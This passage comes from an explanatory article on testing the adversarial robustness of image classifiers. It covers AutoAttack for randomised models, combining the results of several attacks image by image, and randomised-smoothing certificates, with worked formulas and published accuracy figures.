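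AutoAttack's version for randomised models runs only APGD, averaging 20 gradients at each step, and leaves out the Square Attack. When the software detects randomness, it suggests this version in a warning that Boytsov and colleagues call easy to miss. RobustBench avoids the problem by not accepting randomised models. AutoAttack can still work better than standard PGD against randomness. On an ensemble of three different adversarially trained networks without front ends, standard PGD left 64% accuracy and AutoAttack left 47%.

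AutoAttack is a sensible minimum test for a new defence, but a defence with unusual parts also needs an attack designed around them. Researchers in 2026 still treat AutoAttack as the standard test, and Gonçalves and colleagues describe it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark for robustness. However, it greatly overstated the robustness of the dummy-class defence described earlier.

### Counting image by image

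Testers who have run several attacks should combine the results image by image. Suppose a model classifies 100 clean images correctly. PGD succeeds on 20 of them, a transfer attack with the same budget succeeds on 33, and both succeed on 15.

| | Transfer attack fails | Transfer attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| PGD fails | 62 | 18 |
| PGD succeeds | 5 | 15 |

At least one attack broke 20 + 33 − 15 = 38 images, so the measured robust accuracy is 62%. Separate reports would give 80% for PGD and 67% for the transfer attack. Quoting only the lower figure, 67%, would count five images that PGD broke as robust. Without per-image records, a reader could work out only that the combined figure lies between 47% (no overlap) and 67% (the transfer attack also broke every image that PGD broke).

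The record also helps testers diagnose masking. Here PGD missed 18 of the 38 images known to be vulnerable, so the tester should try to improve the PGD attack before trusting either figure.

Gonçalves and colleagues combine their own attacks in this way. The strongest single attack in their set left the ResNet-18 with A3 at 52.33% accuracy, and combining the attacks image by image lowered this to 51.04%. Yadav and colleagues instead report the lower of two overall accuracies, so their figures may be slightly too high.

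### Certified robustness

Attacks can only lower the upper limit on robust accuracy, so testers who want a lower limit need a certificate, or proof.

Randomised smoothing is a way to certify large networks. Jeremy Cohen and two co-authors proved its standard guarantee in 2019. It starts with any classifier and builds a smoothed version, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The noise for each pixel value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the top class has probability p_A under this noise and the runner-up has probability p_B, the smoothed label can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

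R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29. Testers usually estimate only p_A and assume the worst case for the runner-up, p_B = 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the classifier labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "cat". Allowing for sampling error, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 98.9%. The certified radius is then 0.25 × 2.29, or about 0.57.

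The proof works because moving the image a short distance moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily. After a move of length d, the probability of "cat" is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

where Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, a move of 0.3 leaves "cat" with at least 86%. The guarantee falls to 50% at a distance of 0.57, beyond which another class might win.

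A randomized smoothing certificate covers both white-box and black-box attacks because it applies to every image within the certified radius, however an attacker finds it. Gradient masking can't inflate the result because the calculation uses only predicted labels. However, the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and it has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on sampling.

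Larger radii require more noise, which makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen et al. reported these results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using the best of three noise levels for each radius. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of clean images correctly.

| ℓ2 radius | Accuracy certified at that radius | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 44% |

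In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and several colleagues raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each image before passing it to a stronger classifier.

A certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is very small. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and changing each by 1/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.5. The certificate therefore doesn't cover this invisible change, or the larger changes that the usual ℓ∞ budgets allow. It also gives no useful guarantee against rotating or cropping the picture, which can move it much further.

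Other methods certify ℓ∞ budgets directly, but the certified networks are much less accurate. In 2023, Alessandro De Palma and colleagues certified about 35% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, using a network with a clean accuracy of about 53%. Later work may have improved on this. The most robust model in the RobustBench comparison described earlier still classified about 75% of images correctly under AutoAttack at the same budget, but there is no proof that it is robust on any of them.
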